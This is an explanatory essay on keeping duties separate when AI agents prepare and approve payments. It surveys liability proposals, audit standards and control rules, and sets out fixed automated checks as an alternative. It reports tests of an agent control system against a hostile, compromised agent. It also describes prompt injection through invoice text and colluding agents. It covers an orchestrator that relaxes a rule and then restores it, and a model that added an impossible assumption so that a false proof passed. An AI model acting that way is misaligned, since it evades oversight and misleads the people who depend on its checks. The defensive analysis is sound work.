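Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the Algorithmic Corporation or A-corp, so that there is something to penalize. Humans own it and AIs run it. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners must disclose who they are, and a public registry records any change of ownership.

An A-corp acts through cryptographic keys. When the owner sets it up, one AI receives a master key, and anything that AI does with the key is legally the A-corp's act. The keyholder can issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents. One token might let an agent inspect network settings but not change them, and another might let an agent spend up to $100. A bank that receives a request checks the token against the registry and doesn't need to know which model made the request. An investigator can later trace the token back to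 the master key, the A-corp and its human owner, which solves the problem of thin identity.

Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and they would hold both through the A-corp. A court can take these assets if the A-corp causes harm, so the keyholder has reason to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and to watch the others. A-corps that manage this badly will lose their assets and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals, so nobody has to determine how many AIs each A-corp contains.

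Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, as shareholders do. Courts could still reach their personal assets in some cases, such as when an owner ordered the wrongdoing or gave the A-corp too little capital.

### Two duties inside one A-corp

An A-corp's keyholder could give one agent a token for preparing payments and another agent a token for approving them, and its bank could require both tokens. If neither agent could obtain the other's token, the agents would be distinct, and the log would record which agent did what. The keyholder would also have a motive to choose a good approver, since a wrong payment would come out of the assets it needs.

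The arrangement would still lack separate accountability. In an ordinary company, the clerk and the manager are each personally liable for their own wrongdoing, in addition to whatever the company owes. Agents inside an A-corp have no such liability because, as Arbel and colleagues write of AI systems, "legal identity bottoms out with the A-corp". Damages come from the same assets whether the preparer or the approver was at fault. The keyholder also still controls both roles, and could issue both tokens to one agent or use the master key and skip the approver. Finally, the incentives that make an A-corp coherent lead it to prefer agents with the same goals, but an approver is more useful if its goals sometimes favor refusal.

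Two A-corps with different owners would come closer to segregating duties. A company could hire one to prepare payments and the other to approve them, under a contract that made each pay for its own failures. The public record of ownership would help the company check that the two were really separate.

But an approving A-corp with assets can be tempted as well as punished, because it needs money for whatever it is trying to do. Suppose a thief offers it half of the $48,000, and the theft has a 60 per cent chance of being discovered. If it is discovered, the A-corp must repay the full $48,000, or as much of it as its assets cover.

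| Approving A-corp's own assets | If undiscovered (40%) | If discovered (60%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | gains $24,000 | loses $10,000 | gains $3,600 |
| $50,000 | gains $24,000 | loses $24,000 | loses $4,800 |

The poorer A-corp does better by taking the bribe because it has too little to lose. On these figures, an approver needs at least $16,000 of its own at stake for refusing to be the better choice. A company that hired an A-corp would have to check the A-corp's capital as well as its accuracy.

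A-corps remain a proposal. Argentina's government came closest to creating one on 29 May 2026, when it sent Congress a bill to allow companies run by AI agents. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel and colleagues approve of the bill's rule that such a company must answer with its assets for harm its agents cause. They object that without a registry, keys or disclosure of owners, a victim may be unable to tell which company to sue. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial and political system. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents are entering that system anyway, and that registration would make them identifiable and their assets legally reachable.

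Argentina has moved back towards human owners. According to Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous kind of company in the original bill needed a human representative for some acts, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that in August the governing party's Senate leader announced an amendment that would require someone to be responsible for how an automated company operates. The responsible party could be another company, so the amendment alone would not guarantee that a named human answers for each decision.

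### When the agents come from different suppliers

Most companies will buy their agents, and may buy the preparer and the approver from different suppliers. If both fail, the company has to work out which supplier to pursue.

Anita Srinivasan argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that current law assumes a single agent. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't divide liability among three companies whose agents acted together. Older doctrines also have gaps. The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, whereas an orchestrator may choose an agent while the work is under way. An employer's liability for its staff depends on someone having authorised the act. And a court can't divide the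 blame between joint wrongdoers without knowing what passed between them.

Srinivasan would therefore require a log at every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that can be traced to its developer. Legislators would choose a rule for dividing liability, and one option is to presume that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless that developer shows otherwise. This would give victims an obvious defendant, and it fits best when the orchestrator picked the other agents. If the company picked those agents and told the orchestrator to send the approver only summaries, the orchestrator's developer may have had little to do with the failure.

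*Operational Agency* (2026) offers a way to separate those cases by judging the developer on the AI system's characteristics at deployment, and the user on what they did in light of those characteristics. If the supplier had warned that the approver was unreliable on changed bank details and the company used it for them anyway, the company would bear more of the fault.

The choice of liability rule can matter a great deal when one supplier is insolvent. The mock-juror study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) trained participants on two common rules. Under comparative negligence, a victim's compensation falls by the victim's share of the fault. Joint and several liability means that a defendant who is only partly at fault may have to pay the other defendants' shares as well.

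Applied to version B, suppose a court finds the company 25 per cent at fault for never calling the supplier, the preparing agent's supplier 25 per cent, and the approving agent's supplier 50 per cent. The company can then claim $36,000 of its $48,000. If each supplier pays only its own share, the preparer's owes $12,000 and the approver's $24,000. Should the approver's supplier be bankrupt, the company gets just $12,000. Joint and several liability would let it collect all $36,000 from the preparer's supplier. That protects the company, and gives each supplier a reason to care who is on the other side of the check, but it also makes one role pay for the other's failure. (The supplier contracts may limit such claims, whatever the general rule.)

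*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to ordinary corporate law as a simpler model. Corporate law makes the firm liable as a single body, so victims don't have to find the employee at fault. Likewise, an outsider harmed by a wrong payment could claim against the company that used the agents, and the company could then dispute responsibility with its suppliers.

### Who answers for the $48,000

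With a different human owner for each agent, the two owners have different things to explain:

| | Preparing agent's owner | Approving agent's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | Why the agent read $4,800 as $48,000 | Whether the approver opened the invoice, and why it missed the difference |
| Version B | Where the new account number came from | Who checked the change with the supplier, and how |

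In version A, the company should be able to recover the extra $43,200, since the supplier has no right to keep it. After that, the agents' owners mostly have to explain what went wrong. The preparer's owner has to explain the misreading despite the approval, because it would need fixing even if the approver had caught it, and the approver's owner has to explain why the approver missed it, since catching misreadings was the approver's job. If one person owns both agents, nobody has a reason to question either explanation.

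In version B, the thief owes the money but may be impossible to find. The company may still owe its real supplier $48,000. It doesn't matter to the supplier which of the company's agents failed, so to outsiders the initiator and the approver are the same party.

Inside the company, the preparing agent's owner has little to answer for if the agent faithfully copied a false number from the supplier's file, unless that owner also looks after the file. The approving agent's owner has more to answer for if the company had told them to make sure that someone telephoned about changed accounts and nobody did. Neither owner is likely to repay $48,000 from a salary, so the consequence for them will usually be discipline, and the company will bear whatever it can't recover from its suppliers or an insurer. If both owners did all that the company asked, and the forgery would have deceived a careful person,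 the company should bear the loss without disciplining either.

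## What rules and audit standards require of the second person

A company that has decided who answers for its agents may still have to satisfy a regulator or an auditor, so the exact wording of the rules matters. Some rules require the second party to be human, some require a different individual, and at least one can be read as accepting a different role. A regulation binds everyone it covers, a government standard may bind public agencies but be optional for companies, and professional guidance is only advice. Microsoft's recommendation to divide financial work between two agents is a supplier's opinion, and a company couldn't cite it to a regulator as permission.

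### Individuals and roles in NIST's catalogue

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies select controls from it for their computer systems, and many companies use it voluntarily. Under control AC-5, on separation of duties, an organisation identifies the "duties of individuals" that need separating and sets access permissions to match. NIST explains that separation of duties includes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles".

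NIST says the control is meant to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Giving one agent two roles would fit the words "or roles" but defeat that purpose, because a thief who deceives or controls the agent needs no accomplice.

It is harder to tell whether two agents would satisfy AC-5. In the next control, on least privilege, NIST refers to users "or processes acting on behalf of users", but AC-5 has no such phrase. NIST may have meant that only people can hold separated duties, or it may not have been thinking of software as a party when it published this edition in 2020. Either way, the phrase about processes suggests how to count agents. If one clerk operates both the preparing agent and the approving agent, both act on behalf of the same user, and the company would struggle to argue that it had divided the work among different individuals.

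Another control in the catalogue would stop that clerk more directly. An organisation can list software that must not run with higher privileges than the person using it. If the agent is on that list, a clerk who may prepare payments but not approve them could not use it to approve one. NIST explains that people may otherwise indirectly gain privileges beyond those assigned to them.

For especially sensitive actions, an organisation can require dual authorization, which NIST also calls two-person control. Two "authorized individuals" must approve the action, and here NIST doesn't offer roles as an alternative. NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization* adds that each person must be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures". This comes closer than most definitions to requiring judgment as well as a second person's approval. For example, a manager who sees only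 a monthly total is human and authorised, but can't detect a changed account number.

NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual authorization, to make collusion harder. That makes sense for people, who might otherwise collude, as Schikora's pairs of officials did. Rotating copies of one model would achieve very little, because the next copy will probably accept the same forged invoice.

NIST does define independence for software elsewhere in the catalogue. When information passes between networks with different security levels, an organisation can require two independent filters. The filters must have different code bases and supporting libraries, for example from different vendors, and run as separate processes. A company could apply this definition to its two agents by requiring them to use models from different developers. But such models can still share many errors, and NIST doesn't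 present the filters as a substitute for a second person.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is a project to adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI, with separate versions planned for single agents and multi-agent systems. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) In October 2026, the project's page had an outline only for predictive AI, so agencies had no agent version to work from.

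### One individual in control

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, sets internal-control standards for federal agencies in *Federal Internal Control Standards*, better known as the Green Book. According to GAO's *The Green Book*, executive agencies must follow these standards, other organisations may, and the current edition took effect with fiscal year 2026.

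GAO asks management to consider separating authority, custody and accounting. For computerized processes, the aim is that "one individual does not control all critical stages of a process".

Because this test depends on who controls each step, it works better for agents than a rule about who performs each step. The clerk with two agents performs neither step but controls both, so fails the test. An administrator who can rewrite both agents' instructions fails for the same reason. The test is weaker when two managers each control one agent. No individual controls every stage, but the $48,000 could still leave the company without anyone having looked at the payment.

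When an agency relies on AI to "inform, influence, or execute decisions or actions", GAO requires management to control the risks in the data sources and in the processing that follows. GAO has therefore considered AI that carries out decisions, but this requirement concerns data. In its paragraphs on segregation, GAO doesn't specify whether an AI system can approve what someone else prepared, and it describes collusion as something that two or more "employees" do.

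The Green Book also states that automated controls tend to be more reliable because they are less susceptible to human error. It doesn't distinguish there between a fixed rule and a model, but the remark supports fixed rules much better than it supports approval by agents, because an agent can misread $4,800 as $48,000 just as a tired clerk can.

### Two natural persons

European law requires humans much more explicitly. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's human oversight provisions. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a database. An organisation may not act on a match until "at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

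If a stadium's system matched a visitor to a photograph of a banned fan, two trained members of staff would each have to confirm the match before the stadium turned the visitor away. Both must be natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies or other legal entities, so an agent can't be one of the two. Nor could one of Arbel and colleagues' A-corps, even if a legislature created them, because it would be a legal person.

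This requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed the obligations for this class of system to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. The new date also appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt only if EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. This exception could cover some of the technology's most important users.

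artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law, makes the requirement easier to meet. The two people can work for the same organisation, one of them can operate the system, and automatic logging of their verifications could be enough. Such a log would contain two confirmations even if the second person had only glanced at the first person's answer. The nurses in Sydney rarely kept their checks separate, although hospital policy required it.

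For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, including by overriding or stopping it, but it doesn't require a second person. Article 14(5) would not apply to the $48,000 supplier payment, because the payment involves no biometric identification.

### A machine in place of the first person

American rules on making medicines also require two people for many steps, but let a machine replace one of them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (1978), a second person must examine each container of an ingredient that goes to manufacturing to confirm that the quality control unit released the ingredient, the weight is right and the container is properly identified. One person must then add the ingredient to the batch and another must verify this. If automated equipment does the weighing or the adding, one person is enough.

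The general provision in the federal regulations, *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, allows automated equipment to satisfy several of the two-person requirements if "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation". The machine takes the place of the person who does the work. Chromatography Online traces this interpretation to comments that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published with the rules in 1978, and the FDA wrote it into the regulation in 2008. Applied to payments, the same principle would let an agent prepare the $48,000 payment as long as a person, rather than a second agent, checked it.

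Under the regulation's conditions, a manufacturer must routinely calibrate, inspect or check the equipment under a written programme and keep records of this work. Only authorised staff may change the master records. The manufacturer must also check the system's inputs and outputs, with a frequency that depends on how complex and reliable the system is. An AI model would fit awkwardly into such a programme if its supplier could update it without notice, since a check in March might cover a different model from the one in use in April.

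The FDA had once gone further and accepted a computer as the "person" who performs, supervises or even checks a step in drug production. Batch records had to identify that person for each significant step, and manufacturers had asked what to do when it was a computer. *Computerized Drug Processing; Identification of "Persons" on Batch Production and Control Records* (1982) required the manufacturer to document that the program contained adequate checks, validate its performance, and record specific checks at the first step, the last step and any branching steps.

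That document is guidance, which the FDA reissued in 1987. Where it is more permissive than the regulation, a manufacturer should follow the regulation. The FDA's reasoning is still useful, though. It wanted assurance that each step had been done properly, with a record to show it, and thought that a computer might provide as much assurance as a person or more. This argument is about catching errors and does not apply to a thief who would otherwise have to recruit the checker, so it would fit version A of the payment much better than version B.

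The FDA also required the computer to examine the same conditions as a human checker, at least as accurately. To apply this standard to agents, a company would have to measure the checking agent's accuracy on the preparing agent's own mistakes, because a second copy of the same model can match a human approver's overall accuracy and still miss far more of those mistakes.

### Signatures that belong to one individual

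Drug manufacturers also have to follow rules on who can sign an electronic record. The eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) requires each signature to be "unique to one individual" and bars anyone else from reusing it. The organisation must verify the individual's identity before issuing it. Part 11 also defines an electronic signature as the legally binding equivalent of the individual's handwritten signature, which an agent does not have.

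The regulation also bars a manager from getting around this by giving the agent their password, because only the genuine owner may use a signature that relies on a password. The organisation must ensure that any attempt by someone else to use the signature would require at least two people to work together. This provision is meant to prevent an agent from signing alone with a stored password.

Part 11 covers accountability in more detail than the other rules here. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Organisations must have written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions under their signatures, with the stated aim of deterring falsification. These requirements don't ensure that the signer pays attention. Someone who signs many records in one session needs both parts of the signature,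 such as a user code and a password, only for the first. A manager could sign three hundred approvals in a morning without reading them and still comply fully.

### The same payment under four wordings

The European rule and the drug rules don't govern supplier payments, but a company could still use their tests. In the table, "drug rule" means § 211.68, applied on the assumption that the agent meets that section's conditions for equipment.

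| Arrangement | NIST dual authorization | Green Book | EU rule | Drug rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent prepares, two people separately check and approve | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Agent prepares, one person checks and approves | Fails | Passes if someone else controls the agent | Fails | Passes |
| Two agents, each under a different person, and nobody sees the payment | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
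| Two agents under one person, and nobody sees the payment | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The third arrangement passes only the Green Book's test, and a clerk with a forged letter would still have to deceive only software. Most companies probably mean the second arrangement when they speak of keeping a human in the loop. The drug rule would allow that human to also control the agent, which is reasonable for a weighing machine but risky for a payment.

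### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Of the texts discussed here, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026) covers AI in the most detail but has the least legal force. It applies COSO's existing framework to generative AI, including agents. COSO, a private body, published it in February 2026 and warns that regulators may take a different view. Emett, an accounting researcher at Arizona State University, wrote it with four co-authors, one of whom works for Ernst & Young and states that his views are not necessarily the firm's.

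Emett deliberately leaves out established guidance on segregation of duties in ERP systems, the software companies use for purchasing and accounting, but stresses that it remains necessary. He never settles whether one agent may approve another's work, and given that omission, a company shouldn't treat the gap as permission.

He does add a segregation rule specific to AI. People who can configure an AI system should not also have the authority to approve or review its output. This would bar a clerk from writing the preparing agent's instructions and then approving its payments. If the approver is also an agent, a company has to extend the rule and keep whoever configures the approver from controlling the preparing agent.

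Each AI tool or platform should also have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. Such an owner is much less likely to become the nominal owner Elish warns about. But Emett also recommends assigning owners by type of capability, and the preparing and approving agents could both belong to one of his eight types, automated transaction processing and reconciliation. A company that followed this advice literally might give both agents the same owner.

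Emett recommends "human corroboration" in proportion to the risk, and treats a model's output as an assertion that needs evidence. He doesn't ask for a person at every approval. In one of his examples, an agent reconciles accounts and posts the result by itself when its confidence in a match is above a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, and changing the threshold requires approval from several people. For an agent that extracts data from invoices, he suggests human review of unfamiliar layouts and monthly samples to measure accuracy. The layout review might catch the German supplier's 4.800,0, but a confidence threshold might miss it because, as Emett points out, generative AI can be confidently wrong.

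He also lists routing rules that create conflicts between duties among the main risks of agents that coordinate other work. If an agent usually sends a payment to one employee for preparation and another for approval, a changed rule could send both steps to the same person. He recommends naming someone responsible for the workflow, simulating routing changes before they go live, requiring several people to approve them, and counting the conflicts that occur. He also suggests tracking the percentage of automatically approved transactions that stay within the rules, so he evidently expects some approvals to happen without a person. But he doesn't explain how to count conflicts when both steps go to agents, so a company would have to decide for itself whether two copies of one model are one party or two.

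Emett supports using AI to check AI. One of the five approaches he lists is to compare outputs across "independent AI models" or against a fixed algorithm. The others include human review and testing on known cases, and the right mix depends on the risk and on what other controls exist. He doesn't define independence or propose a way to measure it. A company that bought two brands of model could claim to have followed this advice even if both accepted many of the same false invoices.

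Emett distinguishes relying on AI from merely using it, which may be his most useful distinction for auditors. Management relies on an AI system when its output is part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works. In his example, an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI's output. This counts as reliance even though a human approved the entries. The company then has to document the prompt, the configuration and the model version, justify any sampling, and keep enough evidence to show how the control worked.

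If the person responsible for the control repeats the matching on all the items or on a sample, and documents the review, Emett doesn't count it as reliance. However, someone who repeats the matching on one payment in twenty, chosen at random, has a 95 per cent chance of not checking the $48,000 payment with the false account number. A sample is a good way to learn how often the agent misreads invoices, but approving a particular payment to a new account requires someone to check that payment.

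## Fixed automated checks in place of an approver's judgment

Some of the checking that Emett leaves to people needs no judgment. Accounting software can test whether two amounts are equal, and it runs the same test on the three-hundredth payment of the day as on the first. An application control is a check built into business software that applies a fixed rule to every transaction. A company can use such controls in place of an approver by letting the agent propose a payment and having ordinary software test the proposal against rules the agent can't alter. The software blocks any payment that fails the test, however good the agent's explanation is.

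A fixed automated check avoids much of the trouble with a second agent. A rule that compares two records won't repeat the preparing model's misreading of 4.800,0. A thief can't collude with the rule or change its result by submitting the same request ten times. But somebody has to write the rule, and somebody has to keep the records it compares.

### The $48,000 payment, step by step

The agent fills in a form with a few fixed fields for the supplier's number, the purchase order, the invoice number and the amount, so it has nowhere to write an argument. Text injected into the invoice may still lead the agent to fill in the form wrongly, but the software doesn't treat anything in those fields as an instruction.

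The software first compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice in what accountants call a three-way match. Suppose the order is for 40 chairs at $120 each and the warehouse recorded 40 delivered. The amount due is $4,800, so version A of the payment fails the check. The agent's misreading does no harm here because neither the order nor the delivery record came from the agent.

A company will usually want to allow a small difference for freight or rounding, say 2 per cent, which is $96 on this order. Someone who knew the tolerance could overcharge by $96 on each of 500 such orders and take $48,000, so the software also needs a limit on the total of small differences for each supplier. It needs a running total for each order too, because otherwise ten invoices for $4,800 would each match the same order.

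The next check covers the bank details. The safest payment form has no field for an account number. The software takes the number from the supplier's record and holds the payment if the invoice shows a different one. In version B, this prevents payment to a false account number given in the invoice or in injected text. It does not catch a false number in the supplier's record, so the preparing agent must not be able to edit that record or create new suppliers. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity.

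The software then looks for an earlier payment to the same supplier with the same invoice number. It should ignore spaces and punctuation, because an exact comparison would treat INV-1047 and INV 1047 as different invoices. It could also hold any payment that repeats an amount the supplier received in the past 40 days, though that would also hold the monthly rent.

If the payment passes every test, the software issues an approval for that payment alone. As with L3M's build files, the approval includes a hash, in this case of the supplier, invoice number, amount and account number. The program that sends the money recalculates the hash just before sending and stops if it differs from the one in the approval.

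The sending program should also mark the approval as used before it contacts the bank. If the connection then fails, the worst result is a delay while someone gets a new approval. If the program marked the approval after sending the payment, it might crash between the two steps and pay twice.

### Testing the design against a hostile agent

Jing built a system along these lines, with four roles, for an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides on it, an executor carries out only what the gate has cleared, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is ordinary code, not a model. The whole implementation consists of 1,635 lines of code and a file of 17 rules. The gate can allow an action, refuse it or refer it to a person, and if the person doesn't answer, the action doesn't go ahead.

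Jing assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely but couldn't change the gate, the rules or the log. The 313 test cases comprised 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 cases in which something the gate needed was missing or broken. Five of the disguised attacks could never have run on any system, so the main results cover the other 117:

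| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Share of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 | 98.3% |
| Fixed rules applied to the text of each command | 51 | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
| All four roles and the operating system's sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox, which limits what the agent can change regardless of the gate's output, provided much of the protection. The rules and roles stopped 79 attacks, and the sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 that got past them. These counts would probably differ if the defenses were applied in another order, because the sandbox can stop many attacks by itself. When Jing ran 88 attacks with and without the sandbox, 45 succeeded only without it.

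The 7.7 per cent is an estimate, because Jing simulated the sandbox for the full set of cases. When Jing then ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6 per cent) had an effect. The simulation had also predicted five successes among the rerun attacks, but a different five, so the similar rates are only limited evidence that it was accurate.

However, these figures count an attack as successful whenever the gate referred it to a person, as if the agent had approved its own request. The rate would be lower if the person refused some of them. Models given only instructions did far worse when counted the same way. Jing had three models judge 150 actions, 59 of which were disguised attacks. Claude Opus 5 let 53 through, a DeepSeek model 56, and GPT-6 Astra all 59.

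The system wrongly refused 6 of the 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1 per cent. The gate allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its settings let the agent write to a smaller area than the gate's rules did. A payment system could have the same fault if the accounting software permitted transfers of up to $50,000 and the bank blocked any above $25,000. With only 54 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 22 per cent, and a company's own rate would depend on how well its settings agree.

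Running the attacks also exposed four faults that Jing had not found by reviewing the design. One made the gate refuse every request of certain kinds, so the fault looked like strictness. Another lost log entries when several processes wrote at once, about 10 per cent with two processes and 31 per cent with eight. Jing stopped the losses by making the processes take turns. A payment system that lost entries this way could miss a duplicate invoice.

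Jing left collusion between agents out of the test, but a payment system needs to guard against it. Suppose one agent raises purchase orders, a second records deliveries and a third prepares payments, and a thief controls all three. The agents can produce an order for 400 chairs, a record that 400 chairs arrived and a payment of $48,000, and the software pays because all three match.

### A proof checker as approver

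The proof checkers used in software verification are a purer example of a check that doesn't depend on who made the proposal. A proof checker is an ordinary program that rejects a formal proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

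Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes a nonsensical proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. One agent can write both a program and the proof that the program is safe. The checker's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, and a second model's approval would add nothing to that verdict.

Someone still has to choose what to prove. Anthropic's project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), explains that the project automatically converted existing tests into formal statements, which Claude then proved in about 180 million lines. The proofs cover inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running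 Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors, but a library could still return a wrong answer that none of the tests checks for.

If the agent also chooses the property to be checked, it is again approving its own work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that does formal verification, describes a model that had to put the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into formal language (the right answer is 45). The model added a condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The paper also cites a study of an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics. The software accepted 89.5 per cent of the agent's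 statements as well formed, but only 60.5 per cent meant the same as the original.

In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind had agents prove security properties of the reference software for Signal, an encrypted messaging protocol. Humans guided the agent that wrote the definitions, the part of the work that a checker can't do. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, but a reader who trusts the checker needs to review only the roughly 26,000 lines of definitions that the proofs rely on.

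A company could similarly have an agent prove that its payment software never sends money to an account missing from the supplier records. The proof would hold no matter who wrote it. But if the agent could also decide how to state the property, it might prove something weaker, such as that the software never does this with payments the agent has marked as routine. A proof about the software also can't show that the supplier records are accurate.

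### How auditors test a fixed rule

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. In *AS 2201*, its standard on auditing internal control, the PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on an individual, if the company's general IT controls work. These include controls over who can use and change the company's programs.

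The difference matters to an auditor because a small sample can miss a manager's occasional lapses. If a manager overlooks one faulty payment in 20, an auditor who sees how the manager handled 25 faulty payments has a 28 per cent chance (0.95²⁵) of finding no lapse. The auditor would need to see 59 faulty payments for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one lapse. The result may not hold the next year, since the manager could be busier and overlook more.

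An auditor can test a three-way match by entering a payment that agrees with the order, one that exceeds the tolerance and one with no delivery record. The software applies the same rule to every payment, so a few trials can support a conclusion about thousands. But the trials can miss a condition that nobody thought to test. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for a file that holds only positive amounts, which stops being effective once the file includes credits.

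In later years the auditor may rely on the first test without repeating it, after verifying that the control hasn't changed and that the controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking. It suits stable programs, especially purchased ones that the customer can't modify. The standard sets no interval for repeating the test. SAPinsider's *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy* gives the usual interval as three years, or sooner after any significant configuration change.

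The same treatment would be hard to justify for an approving agent, even though it is automated too. The company could freeze the model and its instructions and show that neither had changed, but the first test would support a much weaker conclusion than it would for a fixed check. An agent that judged 25 invoices correctly could still misjudge the 26th, and it may not even repeat its verdict on the same invoice. The PCAOB also lists a control's complexity and the significance of the judgments in it among the factors that affect risk. An auditor would probably have to sample the agent's decisions every year, much as with the manager's.

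### Cases that the rules don't settle

An electricity bill has no purchase order. A supplier may deliver only 30 of the 40 chairs ordered, or ask for a deposit before making any. A company can write rules for some of these cases, but someone has to judge the rest.

A reviewer who receives too many exceptions will check them less carefully. Suppose 50 payments in a thousand fail a rule and 45 of those turn out to be correct. The reviewer learns that the software's flags are usually wrong, and may start releasing payments unread. Having an agent handle the exceptions instead brings back all the difficulties of an approving agent, for the payments most likely to be faulty. The preparing agent also must not decide what counts as an exception, since it could get a furniture invoice past the three-way match by labelling it a utility bill.

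Some judgments don't fit a rule. Comparing documents can't establish whether a consultant's advice was worth $48,000. The software can require a manager to confirm that the consultant did the work, but it tests only whether a confirmation exists. Barbera (2026), in *The AP audit problem starts before the AI*, attributes most failed audits of AI in accounts payable to processes the organisation never defined. A company that has always left consultants' bills to "whoever knows them" can't turn that into a rule until it works out what that person looks for.

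A model can help with such payments if it is allowed to hold them but not release them. It might detect that the consultant's address is also an employee's. A mistaken hold only delays the payment. If an attacker deceives the model, the company is no worse off than with the rules alone, provided nobody has relaxed the rules because the model is there. Jing suggested a similar combination, in which fixed rules override the model on whatever they can express, but did not test it.

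False source data is a more serious problem, because every rule can work as designed and the money can still go to a thief. The PCAOB points out that an automated interest calculation may depend on the integrity of a table of rates. A payment system depends on its supplier records in the same way. In 2024 the PCAOB emphasised that auditors who test a company's controls over electronic information should include its general IT controls and automated application controls where these apply.

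### Who may change the rules and the records

Once fixed rules decide on payments, a thief will try to change the data or settings the rules rely on. After a clerk uses a forged letter to get a supplier's bank details changed, the software will approve every later payment to that supplier, and the money will go to the wrong account. An administrator can act more directly by raising the tolerance from 2 to 900 per cent, which lets the $48,000 payment through without any change to the program.

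Segregation of duties is therefore still necessary, but for these changes rather than for each payment:

| Change | What it could let through | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's bank details | Version B | Someone who telephones the supplier on the number already on file |
| A new purchase order | An invented purchase | A budget holder who didn't request it |
| A delivery record | Payment for goods that never came | Warehouse staff who can't create orders |
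| A tolerance or payment limit | Version A | Someone who neither runs the preparing agent nor manages the software |

A copy of the agent that proposed a change would be a poor choice for the last column, for the same reasons it is a poor approver of payments. People can realistically do this work because there are many fewer changes than payments. A company that makes 300 payments a day might change ten suppliers' bank details a day and a tolerance twice a year, so the person responsible has time to make the telephone calls. That person can also be held accountable for confirming a change, which is not possible with a rule.

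An agent may still draft a new rule or suggest a wider tolerance, but whoever confirms the change needs to see its effect as well as its wording. The software can run the proposed rule on last month's payments and list those whose outcome would have changed. For example, a tolerance of 3 per cent might release six more payments, with $400 of extra charges in total. If the list contains a $48,000 payment against a $4,800 order, even a non-expert could see a reason to object.

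The confirmation has to cover every way of making the change. If an administrator can edit the rule file directly, a confirmation screen in the accounting software won't stop them. Jing stored hashes of the gate's code and rules where the agent could not write, so that anyone could detect a later change. This works only if someone compares the current files with those hashes, and that should not be the person who maintains the rules. The same caution applies to an orchestrator with administrator rights, which could relax a rule, let the agent it controls send the payment, and then restore the rule.

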